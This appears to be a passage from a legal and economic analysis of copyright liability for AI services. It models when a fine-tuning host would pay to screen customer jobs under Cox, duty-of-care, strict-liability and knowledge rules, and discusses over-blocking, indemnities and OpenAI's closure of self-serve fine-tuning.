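Perplexity, an AI search company, is testing how far the volitional conduct requirement protects AI services. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reports that, when Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued it, Perplexity relied on a Second Circuit decision to argue that the user, not the provider, engages in volitional conduct by extracting copyrighted material. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that the company made a similar argument against the two newspapers in February 2026 and blamed the copied articles on "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour. In April, Perplexity (2026) again asked the court to dismiss the newspapers' direct claim over its answers, along with their contributory and vicarious claims.

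Garhart (2026) points out in *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* that most AI companies have relied more heavily on fair use. The newspapers say that Perplexity itself scrapes their paywalled articles and sometimes repeats them word for word. If so, its users ask a question and the company's system chooses what to copy, unlike a customer who orders a recording of a particular programme. A fine-tuning host whose customer uploads the book has a better volition argument than Perplexity, so a ruling against Perplexity wouldn't necessarily decide the host's case.

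The MiniMax ruling shows that an AI company can face a direct claim even though users type the prompts. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge thought the studios' samples plausibly established that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted". He let direct claims over both training and outputs go forward. The system also allegedly added details that users hadn't asked for, which makes it harder to treat the user as solely responsible for the picture. But MiniMax had allegedly trained the model on the studios' works itself, so a host that merely runs a customer's job could distinguish the case.

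The Supreme Court has not treated automation as a complete answer either. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), it held that Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, was itself performing the programmes, even though its system acted only when a subscriber chose one. The majority relied heavily on Aereo's resemblance to cable television. Because the case was about public performance, it did not overrule the Second Circuit on who makes a copy.

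Cox may strengthen the case for relaxing the volition requirement. The Second Circuit limited direct liability partly because contributory liability "stands ready to provide adequate protection". It thought Cablevision's continuing relationship with its customers and its control over what they could record were more relevant to contributory than to direct liability. Since Cox, those facts do very little to establish contributory infringement unless the copyright owner can also show inducement or tailoring. That protection is therefore much weaker, and a copyright owner can fairly ask a court to reconsider how narrowly it defines direct infringement.

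Repairing the gap that way would be risky because direct liability doesn't require knowledge. A host could be liable for all 300 unlawful variants, including those no reasonable check would have found. If each variant copied ten different registered books, the ordinary minimum of $750 per work would come to $2.25 million, for jobs that earned the host $198.

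## What each rule gives developers reason to spend on safety

Suppose the private host with 100,000 jobs can buy a screen that costs $2 a job. That is more than an automatic comparison with a list of books would cost, but much less than a $20 human review. The host would pay $200,000 and stop 240 of the 300 harmful variants. If each would have done $5,000 of harm, screening would prevent $1.2 million of harm, six times its cost.

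Society would be better off if the host bought the screen, but the host pays for it and the benefit goes mainly to authors and other victims. The host's decision depends partly on how much liability the screen would help it avoid.

### The same screen under four rules

Let p be the chance that a harm leads to a paid claim, and assume that each claim costs the host the full $5,000.

Under Cox, a host that hasn't encouraged infringement expects to pay nothing for contributory infringement, whether or not it screens. Screening therefore adds $200,000 to its costs without reducing this expected liability. This assumes that courts judge the service as a whole, and it leaves out direct and vicarious liability.

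The second rule is a duty of care that the screen satisfies, so a host that screens pays no claims, even over the 60 variants it missed. A host that doesn't screen expects to pay 300 × $5,000 × p, or $1.5 million × p. Screening costs $200,000, so it is cheaper once p exceeds 200,000 / 1,500,000, or 13.3%.

Under strict liability, the host pays for harm however careful it is. Even with the screen, it still expects to pay $300,000 × p for the 60 variants it missed, so the screen saves it only $1.2 million × p. Screening is cheaper once p exceeds 200,000 / 1,200,000, or 16.7%.

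Under a knowledge rule, the host pays only for harmful variants that it knew about and left running. If it never looks, it knows of none and pays nothing. Copyright owners can inform the host by sending notices, but this may not give it enough reason to screen. Even if they found all 300 variants and each notice cost $100 to handle, the host would spend $30,000, still much less than the screen costs. The variants would also have done some of their harm before the notices arrived.

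| Rule | Expected cost without screening | Expected cost with screening | When screening is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, without inducement | $0 | $200,000 | Never |
| Duty of care that screening satisfies | $1.5 million × p | $200,000 | p above 13.3% |
| Strict liability | $1.5 million × p | $200,000 + $300,000 × p | p above 16.7% |
| Knowledge rule, if nobody sends notices | $0 | $200,000 | Never |

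A duty of care gives the host more reason to screen than strict liability does. If p is 15%, a host that doesn't screen expects to pay $225,000 under either rule. Screening costs it $200,000 under the duty of care but $245,000 under strict liability, so it would screen only under the duty of care. In practice, though, p would probably be lower under a duty of care, because a novelist would have to prove both that the variant harmed her and that the host was careless.

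### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important unknown is p, which is probably low for private variants because a novelist has to discover that a variant exists, trace it to the host and bring a successful claim. If victims manage this 5% of the time, the screen saves a strictly liable host only $60,000, so the host won't buy it.

Economists usually recommend raising the penalty when wrongdoers are hard to catch. If only one harm in twenty leads to a claim, the wrongdoer should pay twenty times the harm for each claim, or $100,000. American statutory damages can reach that level, since the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000 per work, but the minimum is $750. If each variant copied one book and courts awarded the minimum, a strictly liable host wouldn't screen even if every harm led to a claim, because the 240 claims it avoided would total only $180,000. If each variant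 copied ten books, screening would be cheaper than paying damages once more than about 11% of harms led to claims.

Chinese awards have been too small to give developers much reason to spend on safety. The Hangzhou platform paid about $4,200 for all the Ultraman models and pictures in the case, including the claimant's costs. Screening 100,000 jobs would cost as much as 48 awards of that size. The platform also had legal fees and had to delete the models, so the case cost it more than the award. Still, the financial incentive to buy a screen looks much weaker than the text of China's duty of care suggests.

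The model's result also depends on customers who fail the screen giving up. If half of them took their data to another provider, screening would prevent only $600,000 of harm, which is still three times its cost. Honest customers might leave too, because passing on the $2 cost of screening would raise the fee for the small job priced earlier from 66 cents to $2.66, and the host would be competing with providers that don't screen. On the $48 job with the largest model, screening would add only about 4% to the price.

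Cheaper screening would matter more than most changes in the law. If screening cost 20 cents a job, the thresholds would fall to 1.3% under the duty of care and 1.7% under strict liability. But under Cox, contributory liability gives a host no reason to screen, even at a cent a job.

### Why strict liability can lead to over-blocking

So far the screen has made no mistakes about lawful jobs, but a real one would reject some of them. The host doesn't bear most of the loss when it turns away an honest customer. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, explained why this matters, using a web-hosting company as an example.

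In Hamdani's example, each photograph on a site is worth 200 to the site's owner. One in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing photograph causes 1,000 in harm. Two filters each cost 20 per photograph. Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs and never removes a lawful one. Filter B catches 60%, but also removes a tenth of the lawful ones.

An owner who ran the site on her own computer and was liable for all the harm would choose A, because her expected gain per photograph is 100 with no filter, 120 with A and 110 with B. A hosting company that receives a fixed fee earns the same whatever the photographs are worth to the owner. It therefore considers only the cost of the filter plus its own liability, which is 100 with no filter, 70 with A and 60 with B. It chooses B, although A produces the larger total gain.

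The same thing can happen in fine-tuning. Suppose the $2 screen wrongly blocks 1% of lawful jobs, or 997, and a stricter screen at the same price blocks 10%, or 9,970. The stricter screen stops 270 harmful variants instead of 240, which prevents another $150,000 of harm. If each lawful job is worth $100 to the customer beyond the fee, the extra mistakes cost customers about $897,000, while the host loses only about $5,900 in fees. Under strict liability, any host that finds screening worthwhile would choose the stricter screen.

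Competition may discourage providers from rejecting good data, because customers can leave a provider that keeps doing so. Hamdani thought competition would not always be enough, partly because customers often don't know how much data their provider removes. He suggested requiring providers to tell customers about removals straight away.

He also considered keeping strict liability but reducing the penalties, and concluded that this works only when a provider earns a share of what its customers earn. Even then, making it work is harder than he suggests. In his example, a host that receives 10% of a site's revenue would choose filter A if the penalty were just under 200. But by his own figures, at a penalty of 200 the host would lose 11 per photograph with either filter and break even with none. A penalty low enough to stop a provider from blocking too much may therefore be too low to make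 it screen at all.

Under negligence, which is much the same as a duty of care, a court decides how much screening is enough, so a provider that meets the standard gains nothing by screening more strictly. But the court needs to know what screening costs, how often it works and how many honest customers it harms. If providers can't predict what a court will require, they may screen too much as a precaution. A regulator could set a clearer standard, but Hamdani pointed out that regulations may be out of date by the time a court applies them. This is a serious problem for AI because the technology changes so quickly.

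He was more critical of knowledge rules. They prevent most over-blocking but encourage providers to ignore misconduct, so he would use them only alongside regulation that requires some monitoring.

### The case against immunity

Ten economists and legal scholars had the opposite concern, that companies would do too little. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Kenneth J. Arrow*, Arrow, Ayres and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to side with the film studios and record companies in Grokster. Two of the signers, Landes and Lichtman, had already examined the economics of indirect liability in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2003).

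Arrow and colleagues objected to the lower courts' reading of Sony, under which a company was immune once its product had enough lawful uses. They wrote that this immunity "completely destroys any incentive for the firm to do better", even when prevention is cheap and wouldn't interfere with lawful use. The first row of the table shows the same result. The Court didn't have to resolve their objection in Grokster, and in Cox it moved further from their position.

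They did not want companies to be liable for everything. A telephone company could reduce prank calls by monitoring its lines, but this would invade privacy and interfere with ordinary calls. They thought liability made most sense when victims couldn't effectively sue the wrongdoers and the company could prevent the harm cheaply. A fine-tuning host meets the second condition if a good screen exists. The first is less clear. The host's records identify the customer, but a customer who paid 66 cents for a variant may not be able to pay damages.

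They also proposed a lighter remedy, under which innocent companies would face court orders but not damages. An order to delete one variant would be cheap for a fine-tuning host to obey. But a host that faced only such orders would have little reason to screen before anyone complained.

They also argued that a court should compare a lawful use with the next best lawful way of doing the same thing, which helps with the unit of analysis. File-sharing software can distribute the Bible, but people can already get free copies from websites and churches, so the software adds very little. By the same reasoning, if a variant is trained on one novelist's books, its ability to draft emails is worth almost nothing, because the base model could already do that. Blackmun's footnote in the Betamax case leads to the same conclusion.

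Arrow and colleagues disagree with Hamdani about whether liability should also make a service more expensive. Their brief describes a shop whose delivery vans cause accidents that care can't prevent. If the shop has to pay for those accidents, it raises its prices and makes fewer deliveries, and the economists thought it should. Hamdani assumed that internet providers shouldn't have to offer less service because of harm they can't prevent. For the host, the 60 variants that get past the screen do $300,000 of harm, or $3 for each of the 100,000 jobs. If the host were liable for all of it, people sorting contracts would pay most of that $3. That seems hard to justify, since they have nothing to do with the copying, so Hamdani's assumption suits fine-tuning better.

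### A test of reasonable alternatives

Copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer proposed replacing the Sony rule with a test from product liability law. A court would ask whether the seller could feasibly have used a different design that reduced harm by more than it reduced the product's usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won, because the changes available when it made the Betamax would have inconvenienced lawful users considerably and prevented little harm to copyright owners.

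For AI services, a court could extend the test from design to process and consider whether a provider filtered prompts and outputs, closed the accounts of repeat infringers, and paid people to attack the system before release to find weaknesses. The court might even fault a provider for refusing to let outside researchers study its model. The test resembles Posner's cost test in Aimster, but it covers more of what a provider does after it sells the product.

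In the example, a host that didn't use the $2 screen would fail the test, because the screen prevents $1.2 million of harm and costs about $300,000, including the losses of the honest customers it blocks. The host would not have to buy the stricter screen, which would prevent only another $150,000 of harm and would cost customers about $897,000. The other 99,700 lawful jobs would not excuse a failure to screen, so the result would depend much less on the unit of analysis.

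The test could also apply to a developer of downloadable weights, which usually faces little risk of secondary liability. For example, removing duplicate copies of books from the training data makes a model less likely to memorise them. A court could ask why a developer hadn't done that, even if the developer had no contact with users.

Vicarious liability depends on control, so it gives a host a reason to hand customers the model file and stop overseeing its use. That is a bad incentive, because a host that keeps the model can update it, withdraw an unsafe version and cut off a customer who misuses it. Congress could therefore limit hosts' vicarious liability in return for reasonable precautions.

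There are good objections to the test. A court would have to decide, perhaps years later, which precautions were available when a provider trained a variant. AI companies keep much of this information secret, and in Grokster Justice Breyer doubted that judges could settle such technical disputes well. A small provider with a winning case might also be unable to afford the experts to prove it.

The test could even discourage safety research, because a company that invented a better filter might then have to use it. Product makers have less of this problem, since buyers generally want safer products and will pay for them, but some customers of a fine-tuning service would prefer a worse copyright filter. The danger is greatest if providers develop most of the filters themselves. An independent filter company would benefit from a rule that made providers buy its filters.

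Another objection is that the test might slow AI development. The largest companies could easily afford a $200,000 screen, but a new company offering cheap fine-tuning might be unable to. A court could consider this when deciding what was reasonable, but that would make the standard even harder to predict.

American courts can no longer adopt this test in contributory infringement cases, because Cox limits liability to services that induce infringement or are tailored to it. Congress could adopt the test, but it would have to decide whether to limit it to copyright. A host that screened for copied novels but ignored deepfakes would comply with a copyright-only statute while preventing only some of the harm.

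### Google's change of defence

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to the change in the law. After Cox, Google dropped its safe harbour defence in the counterfeit textbook case. The publishers had been asking to see takedown notices that other copyright owners had sent Google, and the judge ruled that they no longer needed the notices, Bloomberg Law reported.

Google's decision is what one would expect if the safe harbour had become less valuable. A company that relies on it may have to show opponents how it handled complaints, which is a heavy burden to accept for protection against a liability it probably no longer faces. But Google changed only its argument in one lawsuit, and the ruling is not evidence that Google stopped answering takedown notices or spent less on preventing infringement. If companies regularly made this choice, however, copyright owners would less often find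 out how well those companies handle complaints.

### What fine-tuning providers check

Microsoft and OpenAI both screen fine-tuning jobs, though mostly for harms other than copyright infringement. According to a March 2025 version of Microsoft's guide to fine-tuning OpenAI models on its cloud, customers don't pay for a job that fails because of harmful training data. Microsoft therefore loses money when it blocks an honest customer, though the customer may lose much more.

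OpenAI tells customers which of its safety tests their variant failed, so they can change the data and try again. This resembles Hamdani's suggestion that providers notify customers, and it makes mistakes easier to correct. It also helps dishonest customers learn what to disguise.

Customers have complained about over-blocking. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file even though its public moderation tool flagged none of the examples. The rejection may still have been correct. According to the error message, OpenAI also blocks files that would train a model to produce forbidden outputs, and a set of examples can do this even if each one looks harmless.

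Another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, is better evidence. A customer training a model to plan data analysis found that a dataset that had once passed now failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Neither thread shows how common such mistakes are.

The lack of a copyright category in OpenAI's tests is harder to explain. Under the material contribution rule, which Cox ended, a provider that looked for infringement could gain the knowledge that made it liable, so it had a financial reason not to look. Cox removed most of that risk, but also the liability that might have made screening worthwhile. A simpler explanation may be that it is hard to tell who owns the training data.

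### Who pays when a customer is sued

Indemnities give providers a different reason to prevent infringement. An indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's costs if someone sues over the product. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over what its Copilot assistants produced, and to pay any damages, provided the customers had used its built-in filters. A company that makes this promise has a reason to improve its filters even if it isn't directly liable to the author, because it pays when they fail. The customer also has a reason to leave the filters on, because the promise depends on it.

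Indemnifying customers works well for accidental copying, such as when a variant trained to reproduce a style also reproduces passages from other authors' books. It does much less about a customer who uploads a pirated novel in order to copy it. Indemnifying that customer would attract people who intend to infringe, so a sensible indemnity for fine-tuning would exclude infringement caused by data the customer had no right to use. Most of the 300 harmful variants would not be covered.

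### Other reasons to screen or close

The evidence suggests that OpenAI decided to end fine-tuning for reasons other than legal risk. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". OpenAI announced the change about six weeks after Cox had reduced its potential liability, so copyright risk seems an unlikely reason for the decision.

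OpenAI also restricted access by how much customers used the service, not by what they trained. In July 2026, it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A company would do this if it wanted to close a product with few active users, whereas one worried about harmful variants would have restricted risky customers first.

A company's own explanation isn't conclusive, and Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for improving AI systems without retraining the model. But he also reported that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's. If legal risk had made fine-tuning unattractive, those companies would probably be withdrawing it too.

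Payment firms can give a host a much stronger reason to act than a novelist can. Suppose losing card payments would cost the host $2 million, and screening would reduce the chance of this by 15 percentage points. Screening would then save $300,000 on average, more than it costs, even if the host faced no liability. Civitai's ban on models of real people shows how quickly such a threat can work. However, a host under this pressure has the same reason to over-block as Hamdani's website host, because the payment firm doesn't compensate customers who are turned away.

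Reputation works in a similar way, but only if the public finds out. A provider whose variant produced sexual images of children would face far worse publicity than one whose variant copied a novel, which may help explain which harms providers check for. Reputation gives less protection to little-known authors.

Regulation can be more precise, and it doesn't depend on a victim discovering a private variant. Under the European ban on nudification systems, a regulator can test the service and ask what safeguards it has. Even a 1% chance of the maximum €35 million fine has an expected cost of €350,000, which is more than the screen costs. But a provider responding to that risk would buy a screen for sexual images, and could pass every test without checking for copied books.
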